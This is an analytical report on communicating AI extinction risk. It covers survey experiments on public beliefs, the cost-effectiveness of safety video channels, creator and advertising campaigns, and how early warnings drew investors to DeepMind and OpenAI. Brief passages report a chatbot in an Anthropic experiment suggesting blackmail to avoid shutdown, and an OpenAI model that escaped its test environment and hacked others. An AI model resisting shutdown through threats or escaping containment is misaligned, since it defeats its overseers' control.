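The Existential Risk Observatory ran two tests on the general public. In the first, published in March 2023, ten groups of 50 American and Dutch adults each read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles.

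In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory showed one news item to each of seven more groups of 50 Americans. Before and after, it asked participants to list extinction threats, as it usually did, and to estimate the chance of extinction from AI and rate their concern from 0 to 10.

| News item | People who added AI to their list or moved it up | Rise in average estimate (percentage points) | Rise in average concern |
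|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time, essay by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, video on the White House's response | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |
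| Fox News, article on an AI "godfather" | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |

The first column of results probably overstates what people learned. People who watch a video about AI ending humanity will think of AI when asked, minutes later, what might end humanity. The measure also counts only people who moved AI up the list, so it would show an increase even if people were changing their answers at random. The probability estimates are a better measure because they can fall as well as rise.

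Yudkowsky's essay, which demanded a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development, raised estimates the most, by 11 points. A blunt message evidently doesn't put everyone off, although with 50 people in each group, the difference between 11 points and 8 or 9 means little. The essay by Barten, who directs the Observatory, was among the least effective by this measure, so the Observatory doesn't seem to have biased the test in its own favour.

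The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80% of viewers and readers had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the outlets also carried different material. The Fox News video reported the White House's response to concerns about AI, while CNN and CNBC interviewed experts who wanted a pause. To isolate the effect of trust, the Observatory would have to show people the same text under different logos.

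Neither test had a comparison group or a follow-up. The Existential Risk Observatory cited earlier research on different messages, in which about half of such effects lasted. Applying that rate to the first test would leave 3.4 of its 6.8 points, but this is a guess. The effect of a first exposure may also be harder to repeat, since the Observatory now finds that many more people name AI without prompting.

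### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the study of the Harvard audience, compares newcomers with people who already knew the argument. In March 2026, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, gave a 13-minute talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 filled in an anonymous survey both before and after the event.

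Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the average is the fairer measure because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Most people, 54 of the 89, stayed in the same range.

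| Familiarity with the argument before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

All the groups started with similar estimates, so newcomers were not simply catching up with the rest. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to judge counterarguments, such as that language models learn from human writing and may therefore grasp human values. A simpler explanation is that the experts had heard Soares's case before. Their average fell only because two people lowered their estimates, so the table is better evidence that the talk left experts' estimates unchanged than that it made them more sceptical.

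Soares co-wrote a study of his own talk with the event's moderator. Both might have wanted the evening to look effective, though they did report the unfavourable result for experts. The design had larger problems. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and there was no comparison group. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the least impressed left early, the average would have risen without anyone being persuaded. The organisers asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just heard a lot that was new to them may have decided that they had known only a little, which would produce part of the pattern in the table. Nobody contacted the audience again, so all these changes may have faded within a week.

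If the pattern is real, a talk to people who have never heard the argument will achieve much more than the same talk at an AI conference. Gates's interviews may fit this pattern, since there were weak signs that researchers new to the subject were more likely to report a lasting effect. For people who already know the argument, new evidence is probably more useful than hearing it again.

### The "Doomsday" packet

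In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people think differently about AI when a text describes it in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks". To check that their method could detect any change of opinion, they gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic and other severe risks. One excerpt compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. The analysis covered 97 Americans who had read the packet and passed a comprehension quiz.

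These readers came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The team reported the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for testing. Both are strong evidence that opinions changed, but a Bayes factor doesn't measure the size of a change. A small shift that nearly everyone shares can produce a huge Bayes factor.

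The packet made readers feel worse about AI, but the results were inconclusive on whether it convinced them of the warning's central claim, that people might lose control of AI. Campaigners who treat dislike of AI as agreement about AI risk could therefore badly overestimate their success.

Even the finding on testing is less certain than it looks, because the team avoided repetition by asking different questions about testing before and after the packet. If people tend to answer the second set more pessimistically, confidence would seem to fall even if the packet had no effect. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable. Participants received their packets at random, so the team could have compared Doomsday readers with people who read neutral articles, but it tested the packet only by comparing Doomsday readers' answers before and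 after reading. It did not follow up with participants later.

The main experiment compared randomly assigned groups. Among the 718 people who read neutral explanations of AI, describing AI in human terms made little or no difference. This suggests campaigners should worry less about such wording and more about what they claim.

### Extinction or everyday harms

In all of these tests on the public, warnings about catastrophe made people more negative about AI in some way, at least for a few minutes. The Seismic Foundation and its partners nevertheless think advocates should lead with something else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that years of warnings about extinction have failed to produce a mass movement for three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage most with things they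 can relate to their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a chatbot harming their child, but hardly anyone can picture an AI takeover.

In October 2025, the team tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, followed by weapons of mass destruction. People more often chose inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

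This method ranks messages well because people can't rate everything highly, but it can't show that any of the messages works. Nobody in the test signed anything, and people are poor judges of what would make them act. In the team's own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Three messages per theme is also very few. One unpopular message about AI as a therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been neutral.

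Averages can also hide the people an advocate most wants to reach. A message about extinction that bores 98% of people and persuades 2% to change career would score poorly on average, but may still be the best recruiting tool available. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that people already in the AI safety movement responded to this kind of warning, but they think such people are unusual. Their advice therefore applies to building public pressure for laws, and much less to recruiting programmers or researchers.

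An experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* suggests that telling people a harm is close isn't enough to alarm them. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague named Zhang told people that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who heard that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who heard it was decades away. This doesn't refute the Seismic results, because the experiment varied the date and not the kind of harm.

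The Seismic strategy aims to turn anger about everyday harms into laws that also guard against catastrophe. Public pressure over chatbots and suicide could bring in mandatory testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also be useful for more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the pressure might instead bring in age limits for chatbots and then die down. They also acknowledge that they took their psychological reasoning from research in other fields and have not tested it on AI.

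Other critics fear the opposite, that extinction warnings work well enough to distract people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments randomly assigned people to read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. This comparison group makes the results stronger evidence than those of the before-and-after studies.

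The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people thought more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance, but the larger third experiment found no such drop. The team measured these effects shortly after people read the headlines, so it can't rule out a slower effect from years of coverage.

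People filling in a rating scale can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but newspapers have limited front-page space and foundations have fixed budgets. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open whether institutions shift their money and attention. Swoboda and colleagues observed that lawmakers kept acting on deepfakes and fraud, which suggests that any shift has been modest.

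These results are compatible with the Seismic test. Extinction can be the weakest of six messages and still raise concern without reducing anyone's concern about other harms. The choice between messages then depends on what the advocate wants people to do. According to *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation that surveyed 1,200 Americans, fear and a credible message mattered most for making people see a risk. Believing that regulation would work seemed to matter even more than either for whether people supported it, yet most of the tested messages offer no remedy.

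Some campaigners may be able to raise both current harms and catastrophic risk. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women gave moment-by-moment reactions to messages about AI. The firm recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then discussing the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then raising catastrophe. The escape gives the audience a real event that connects current problems to catastrophe. However, focus groups are small, and a firm that sells message testing has some interest in finding a message that works.

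In *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He is concerned, however, about organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. This is a fair criticism of anyone who talks about jobs only because the topic polls well. It applies less to campaigners who also care about jobs and are open about their other reasons. Openness is also prudent, because a voter who learns that a campaign about children was really about extinction may stop trusting both messages.

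### A trial among programmers

None of these studies tested working programmers, and none combined a random comparison group with a follow-up months later. A decisive trial would need both. It would recruit programmers through a general survey about their work, so that people already interested in AI risk were no more likely than others to join, and randomly assign each of them to read one of five texts:

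- an article about an unrelated software topic, for comparison
- a technical account, in the style of the texts that researchers preferred, of how current AI systems have deceived or disobeyed their users
- the full argument that AI could cause human extinction
- an article about AI and programmers' jobs
- a sceptical essay that treats AI as a normal technology

The texts would be equally long and carry the same author's name, to avoid the doubts about status in the readings study. Advocates and sceptics would each approve the text that represents their side. Researchers would ask everyone to estimate the chance of extinction beforehand and again six months later, in what would look like a routine follow-up to the general survey. They would also measure fidelity by asking people to explain the argument and its main weakness.

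The most important measure would be behavior. Months after the reading, researchers could offer every participant the same free course on AI safety, which would take several evenings. If 2% of the comparison group started the course, the trial would need about 1,140 people in each group at the end to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 4%. If 30% dropped out over six months, it would have to start with about 1,630 in each group, or roughly 8,200 programmers in all, and somewhat more to allow for multiple comparisons. The trial would be large but feasible, as Stack Overflow's annual survey reaches several times as many developers.

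A sixth group could have a conversation like the ones Gates held. At 45 minutes each, 1,630 conversations would take about 1,200 hours, or around eight months of full-time work for one person. This would be by far the most expensive part of the trial, but it would show whether the conversations caused the lasting effect that 51% reported.

The sceptical essay might be the most informative text. If it lowered programmers' estimates by as much as the extinction argument raised them, they would simply be moving towards whatever they had read last, and advocates would have little reason to be encouraged. If only the extinction argument had a lasting effect, advocates would have better grounds for thinking that their case, and not just the act of presenting one, had changed people's minds.

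## The reach and cost of videos and creator campaigns

The experiments on articles and talks already had an audience, but campaigners have to find one, and many now look on YouTube and TikTok. In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to work out how much it costs to reach people this way. They hoped to do for AI safety roughly what GiveWell does for global health charities, and they started with video because its data was the easiest to get.

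### What a dollar buys

Their basic unit was the viewer-minute, which is one person watching one minute of video. For each channel they calculated

weighted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

Abramovitch estimated the minutes people spent watching by multiplying each video's views, its length and the share of it that people watched. He took the views and lengths from YouTube, and assumed that people watched a third of each video unless the creator sent him better figures. His costs included equipment, editing and the creator's time, which he valued at a market salary even if the creator had worked unpaid. He subtracted any income from adverts and sponsors.

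The other three factors are weights, and each funder can choose their own.

- **Qa, audience quality,** is how much it matters that these particular people are watching. A random person anywhere in the world scores 1, and most audiences score between 1 and 10. An audience made up solely of the American president might score a billion.
- **Qf, fidelity,** is how well a video gets an important message across. Abramovitch set the average of Robert Miles's videos at 1. If a funder would trade three minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, that video scores a third.
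- **Qm, alignment of message,** has nothing to do with aligning AI. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the funder most wants to send. If that message is "work on AI safety" and the funder values "pause AI" half as much, a video calling for a pause scores 0.5. A video urging companies to build AI as fast as possible might score −1.

Miles has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Abramovitch estimated that people had watched his channel for 31.6 million minutes. Assuming Miles cost $100,000 a year, or $1 million in total, that is about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar before weighting. Abramovitch rated the audience at 12. He thought many of Miles's viewers were young technical people. He also asked about 50 people, mostly at San Francisco meeting places, which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and everyone named Miles first. Miles's fidelity is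 1 by definition and he gets full marks for alignment, so only the audience rating raises his score, from 32 to about 380.

Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good channels deliver about 150 to 300 weighted viewer-minutes per dollar, or two and a half to five hours. The best results came from channels that earned money from adverts and sponsors, and from well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. For comparison, they worked out what a dollar would buy in other ways:

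| Way of buying attention | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| Paying people the world's average wage, about $6 an hour, to watch | 10 |
| Promoting an existing video on YouTube, at 3 cents for a 15-second view | 8 |
| A 30-second Super Bowl advert, at $8 million for 120 million viewers | 8 |

The gap between these figures and the channels' 150 to 300 is misleading, because only the channels' figure includes the weights. Before weighting, Miles's channel did about four times as well as the adverts, not 20 or 40 times. Abramovitch and Chen suggested tripling the Super Bowl figure to 24, since most of the viewers are American. But Abramovitch also suggested income as a rough guide to audience quality, which would give the average American about seven times the weight of a person chosen at random. On that basis the Super Bowl advert scores more than 50. However, these sums leave out the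 cost of making the adverts, and people who choose to watch a video are probably more interested than people who are shown an advert.

### How far the answer depends on judgement

Creators soon disputed their scores. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips of interviews about AI on TikTok, found his account listed at 18. Abramovitch had asked him for viewer-minutes but received only the number of views, so he estimated the viewer-minutes himself, and his figure was about ten times too low. Abramovitch had also put the cost at $24,000, although Trazzi had worked only four weeks on a grant of $2,000 a week. After correcting both numbers, Trazzi got a score of 389.

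Abramovitch was willing to correct the data but not the cost. He thought the cost should be $26,000 because Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks, whether or not he was paid. If unpaid work didn't count, creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves for a while. This rule is sensible, and under it the corrected data give 160 minutes per dollar. They also disagreed about quality. Abramovitch had given the TikTok account an overall weight of 0.1. Trazzi thought it should be 2, then lowered this to 1 after another reader doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take much in. The clips score 16 with Abramovitch's weight and 160 with Trazzi's revised weight.

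Miles had a similar complaint. His own records showed 46.4 million viewer-minutes, and he estimated another 97.3 million for the videos he had made with Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. He had also received only about $300,000 in grants. That works out to about 480 minutes per dollar before weighting, 15 times the original estimate. This figure is probably too high, because it leaves out Miles's unpaid time and whatever Computerphile spent on filming him and building its audience. Using his corrected minutes but the original cost of $1 million gives 144 minutes per dollar.

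Creators can settle disagreements about minutes watched by sending their data, but disagreements about the weights are harder to settle. Abramovitch said he would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami, and few people who want more AI safety researchers would disagree. Someone who wants Congress to pass a law might prefer the developer, who probably votes and may know a politician.

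The estimate also covers only channels that survived long enough for people to name them. This matters because success in video is so uneven. AI in Context, a channel run by 80,000 Hours, spent about $160,000 on its first long video and hoped for 15,000 to 50,000 views. It got 8.9 million by December 2025, or about 525 viewer-minutes per dollar before weighting. If a funder had paid for ten such videos and the other nine had got 30,000 views each, the average would have been about 54 viewer-minutes per dollar. Liron Shapira, whose channel Doom Debates came near the bottom, argued that because success is so uneven, most of a young channel's value lies in the chance that it will become very big. Abramovitch stuck to past results because every creator could argue that their own channel would grow.

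Rational Animations, which makes animated films, had more views than any other channel on the list but ranked only eighth. It had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined. People may watch a good film for years after its makers have paid for it, so the money wasn't necessarily wasted. But the low rank makes it harder to justify giving the channel another $1 million instead of giving ten smaller channels $100,000 each.

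### Minutes watched and actions taken

Michael Dickens objected that the hundredth minute a person watches probably matters far less than the first. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, AI in Context second with 36, and Miles and Rational Animations near the bottom with 7 and 5. Another reader pointed out that Abramovitch and Chen's preference for longer videos followed almost directly from their choice of unit. That reader would rather 100 million people watched a two-minute introduction than 4 million watched for an hour, though the total minutes are similar.

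Abramovitch replied that he would take 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour over 100 million watching for two minutes. He accepted that extra minutes are worth a little less, but not much less, because a short clip hardly ever leads anyone to act. He said funders ultimately want people to think harder, change career, protest or write to the government, and that people seem to need one to three years of contact with these ideas before they change career. Drew Spartz, who makes the AI safety channel Species, gave some commercial evidence for this position. He said advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than of a long video, apparently because makers of short clips have trouble getting their audiences to buy or join anything.

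Advertisers' prices are useful evidence because advertisers lose money if they get them wrong. But those prices reflect how well videos sell things, and a person's first exposure to the warning about AI may have other effects. For example, someone who watches a clip to the end is likely to be shown more on the same subject. Chen said a safety video might introduce the topic, persuade someone to act, or inform people already working in the field. He thought short clips were better at introducing the topic and worse at the other two. Trazzi suggested comparing videos only with others that have the same purpose.

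Ranking videos by the actions they prompt can give a very different order from ranking them by minutes watched. In May 2025 Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel, published a video asking viewers to email their representatives using a tool built by ControlAI. The video presented this as a 17-second trick that might save them from AI. Trazzi reports that it led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A Rational Animations video made with ControlAI got about 1.4 million views but, according to people involved, produced many fewer emails. If it produced fewer than 2,000, the rate was below one in 700. Trazzi's explanation is that the first video was entirely about sending the email, while most campaign videos explain AI risk in general and put a link underneath.

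The small channel was clearly better at producing emails. But sending one takes 17 seconds, so 2,000 emails don't show that 2,000 people had come to care much about AI risk. The small channel's viewers may also have been more committed to start with.

There is much less evidence of career changes. Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. If they were the only ones, each career change cost about $333,000 by his estimate. That is close to Cotton-Barratt's rough estimate that a new member of the effective altruism movement is worth $300,000. There are probably others Abramovitch didn't meet, but some of the three might have found the field without Miles.

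### AI in Context

80,000 Hours has published unusually detailed figures for its own channel, AI in Context, which makes cinematic documentaries presented by Aric Floyd. The first was about *AI 2027*, a fictional but closely argued forecast in which AI companies lose control of their systems. The second was about how Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler" in 2025.

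| | *AI 2027* video | "MechaHitler" video |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | 11 cents | about 40 cents |

By the time the team announced its third video in 2026, the first had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million. Links on outside sites and apps supplied only 4% of the first video's traffic and 1.1% of the second's. This fits Goel's finding that popular content mostly spreads by broadcast, in this case through YouTube's recommendations. Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known science presenters, told his followers to watch the second video twice, but the team could find no noticeable rise in views, though many new subscribers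 mentioned him.

The team had good data on minutes watched but little on who was watching or whether anyone changed their behaviour. It also wasn't sure what to ask viewers to do. For the third video, about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, it tried to make the next steps clearer and built a web page that directs people to background reading, training or opportunities.

Without such data, 80,000 Hours had to guess how an hour of viewing compares with an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach and probably pay less attention, but they are less likely to have found its ideas some other way. The team thought an hour of viewing might be worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour of reading. The first video therefore cost between about 34 cents and $34 per equivalent hour of reading, and the second between about $1.25 and $125.

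The team considers even the most pessimistic of these values competitive with the organisation's other work. This is more plausible for the first video than for the second. According to a review of the organisation's work from 2023 to mid-2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025), it spent $10.38 million in 2024 and recorded about 579,000 hours of use of its material, or about $18 an hour. This comparison is rough, because the money also paid for one-to-one career advice, where an hour presumably achieves far more.

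A fairly simple follow-up could narrow this hundredfold range. 80,000 Hours could ask everyone who applies for career advice where they first heard of the organization, later check who took a job in AI safety, and compare viewers with readers directly.

Some of the channel's followers also questioned how faithfully the videos conveyed their sources. One complained that the first video never made clear how heavily the *AI 2027* forecast depends on its writers' own guesses, and another critic said that the video didn't really make an argument. In the third video, the team tried to go through a whole argument and included interviews with people who disagreed with the book. A reader of the announcement then worried that this video was too technical for a general audience.

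### Paying other people's channels

Before it had a successful channel of its own, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships, which reached hundreds of millions of people. The results met or exceeded its expectations on average. But in the second quarter of 2025 an internal analysis found that the adverts weren't attracting especially promising people as cheaply as it wanted, and 80,000 Hours planned to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

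80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 attributes slower newsletter growth and a fall in website visits mainly to the reduction in advertising. Paid promotion had been bringing in readers, but too few of them were likely to change career.

Other groups were moving in the opposite direction, with different aims. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI, and a voter may be as useful to that goal as a machine-learning student. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes how sponsorship extended ControlAI's reach. The videos on the group's own channel in 2025 and 2026 got just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

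The comparison is slightly unfair to ControlAI's own videos, because most people who watched that SciShow episode would have watched SciShow anyway. ControlAI paid to choose the subject for an audience that SciShow had already built. Spartz estimates that sponsoring a video with a million views costs $30,000 to $70,000, or 14 to 33 views per dollar. If ControlAI paid similar rates, it got fewer views per dollar than AI in Context's first video (about 56) and roughly as many as the second (about 16), but with much less risk that few people would watch.

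The money has also created a small industry. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since launching a digital media programme in 2025, and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, supported about a dozen established creators, whose earlier subjects included romance novels and climate change. It required 60% of what they made in those weeks to be about AI's effects on society, which could include effects on jobs as well as the risk of extinction. Janet Oganah, a fellow whose TikTok audience is about 70% women, mostly covers AI and work.

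Creators don't necessarily share their sponsors' views. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, though he takes the concern seriously and wants his viewers to hear a range of opinions. A sponsor who wants the audience to agree might regret this, but a presenter who admits his doubts may be more credible than one who repeats a script.

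Creators also know things about attracting attention that advocates don't. Spartz made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped, but after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a reference to a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, it got 10 million views. YouTube may have recommended it for other reasons too, but changing one word can evidently matter more than most of the budget. Fidelity also suffers, since people who saw the title and scrolled past learned only that an AI had something to do with a murder.

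### Team Human and its 300 million subscribers

In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety (2026) said it had launched three initiatives in a week to mobilise creators, the music industry and others. Through its campaign that autumn, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, the Center asks people to sign a short statement that AI is moving faster than humanity's ability to control it. Signatories also "call for a global slowdown through international agreements". Under the accompanying plan, governments would track the specialised chips used to build advanced AI and set up a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Center said it would deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn, and it collects postcodes so it can pass each American signature to the signer's representative.

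The campaign claims in its headline that the creators who have signed have more than 300 million subscribers. This is plausible as a sum of channel sizes, since the 21 largest channels on its list add up to about 276 million. The engineer Mark Rober has 83.1 million, more than a quarter of the claimed total. Next are Kurzgesagt, which makes animated science films, with 25.6 million, and the entertainer Rebecca Zamolo, with 23.3 million.

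The combined subscriber count greatly overstates how many people have heard the message. It counts someone who subscribes to Rober, Preston and Skip the Tutorial three times, and it includes children who are too young to vote. People also rarely unsubscribe from channels they have stopped watching. Above all, almost none of a creator's subscribers will see the creator's name on a web page, so they will learn about the pledge only if the creator talks about it in a video they watch.

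Suppose the average person on these lists subscribes to three of the channels, so the 300 million subscriptions belong to 100 million people. If 5% of them see something about the pledge, it reaches 5 million people. If one in 40 of those signs, the rate at which Siliconversations' viewers sent emails, the campaign gets 125,000 signatures. At one in 700, it gets about 7,000. Every step is a guess, but even the higher result is less than 0.05% of the advertised number. It would still be a respectable petition, and lawmakers would probably take more notice of 125,000 names sorted by district than of anyone's subscriber count. It is not yet known whether the campaign will change what any of them do.

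The creators' reasons also differ. Joseph's Machines signed because OpenAI models escaped their test environment and hacked a company. Lindsay Nikole signed out of concern for the environment, creativity and critical thinking, and Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation. All three can sincerely support a slowdown, but only Joseph's Machines gives a reason close to AI risk. Team Human is therefore building a broad coalition whose members need to agree on a demand but not on the reasons for it.

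### MIRI's "Do Not Accept" adverts

MIRI spent its first two decades mostly on research papers, essays and conversations with technical people. In November 2026 it launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic, with a film meant for cinemas and outdoor adverts planned for New York. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. The first of its seven terms is "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control", and others cover how little developers understand their systems and the safety promises that companies have broken. Each term is followed by a reply telling readers they don't have to accept it, with links to news reports and other sources.

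In *rcc's Shortform* on LessWrong, rcc (2026) welcomed the spending but doubted that the film would convince anyone new to the subject. The film doesn't define superintelligence, which viewers might confuse with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. More seriously, it stirs up feelings about losing everything we love and then asks people to oppose superintelligence, without explaining how superintelligence could cause that loss. Nearly everyone already thinks human extinction would be bad, but viewers have to visit the website to find out why AI might cause it, and rcc asked how many people would follow up an advert claiming that scientists were trying to kill them.

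Two other members defended it. Caleb Biddulph thought films like *The Terminator* had already made the connection for most people, and that many respond better to emotion first and arguments later. Seth Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none, because if a movement never advertises, people assume few of its members really care. He added that the OpenAI escape had been in the news, so the idea was no longer new. rcc replied that most people's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots, which seem very different from the Terminator.

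None of them had data on this film, but the "Doomsday" packet gives rcc's criticism some support, since it lowered readers' opinion of AI without clearly convincing them that people might lose control of it. Herd's defence works better for people who already know the argument, while others may see only a sad film about technology companies. About a third of Americans in the latest small survey named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction, and a film in the cinema might make the issue matter more to them.

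### Programmers in the audience

Nobody seems to know how many programmers watch these videos. YouTube tells creators their viewers' ages and countries but not their jobs. Trazzi reported that 61% of his TikTok audience was over 35 and a third was American, but not how many write software. Abramovitch's impression was that the Computerphile viewers who found Miles were largely young people interested in science and technology, but he hadn't measured this.

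A video with a very large audience could reach many programmers even if they are a small share of its viewers. If programmers accounted for 1% of the views AI in Context's first video had by the end of 2025, that would be 89,000 views, and 10% would be 890,000. LessWrong had probably reached about 29,000 American programmers by 2012, if its typical reader visited 50 times. The comparison is loose, because the video figures are views worldwide while the LessWrong figure is people in one country, and because 50 visits gave a reader far more of the argument than nine minutes of video can.

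The channels with the most subscribers are probably not the cheapest way to reach programmers. Many of Team Human's largest channels make family entertainment or gaming videos, so a campaign aimed at software engineers would also pay to reach many children. The trading firm Jane Street, which needs people who are good at mathematics, advertises on smaller channels such as Stand-Up Maths, where a larger share of the audience might be worth hiring. Miles's figures also support this, since by his own count about two-thirds of his viewer-minutes came from Computerphile, whose viewers came to learn about computers.

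## Cases in which spreading the warning did harm

A single listener who has enough money and draws a conclusion the speaker didn't intend can outweigh thousands of others. Audience figures don't show this because they count every listener as a gain. The best-documented cases involve the people who founded and funded the companies that now build advanced AI.

### A warning that attracted builders

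The warning makes AI more appealing to people who remember only that it will be powerful. Even people who believe the whole warning may decide that the safest course is to build advanced AI before anyone less careful does.

The British AI company DeepMind found its first big investor, Peter Thiel, at the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Thiel funded the event, and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis met him there, according to LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting, Business Insider reports. Knowing that Thiel loved chess, he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, and Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the next day. In December 2010 Thiel's firm paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind, according to Blockworks, about nine times what Thiel had given the institute at around the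 same time. Jaan Tallinn, another of the institute's donors, said in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, a LessWrong exchange, that he invested later and ended up with about 1% of the company.

DeepMind's founders gave up nearly half of the company for $2.3 million, which suggests they had no better offers. Hassabis had no product in mind, and a prominent AI researcher had called his plan nonsense. Without the conference, DeepMind might have started much later or not at all. The conference probably had a smaller effect on the field as a whole, because large companies began spending heavily on neural networks after one from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

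The warning had a more direct influence on OpenAI. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before they founded it. In a May 2015 message reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepMind's success was probably one of the main reasons for OpenAI's founding.

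The rivalry soon became expensive. The day after OpenAI launched, it raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000 to protect itself against DeepMind's counteroffers. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In January 2015 he had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for safety research. That November he wanted OpenAI to announce a $1 billion commitment, and promised to cover whatever others didn't. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI later put his donations to it at just under $45 million, more than four times his gift for safety research.

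OpenAI's founders understood the warning. In January 2016 a correspondent told Musk that giving AI technology away, as OpenAI then planned to, might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that OpenAI could share less as it came closer to building advanced AI, but that for now openness helped with recruitment. Because the founders already understood the argument this well, a more careful explanation would probably not have stopped them.

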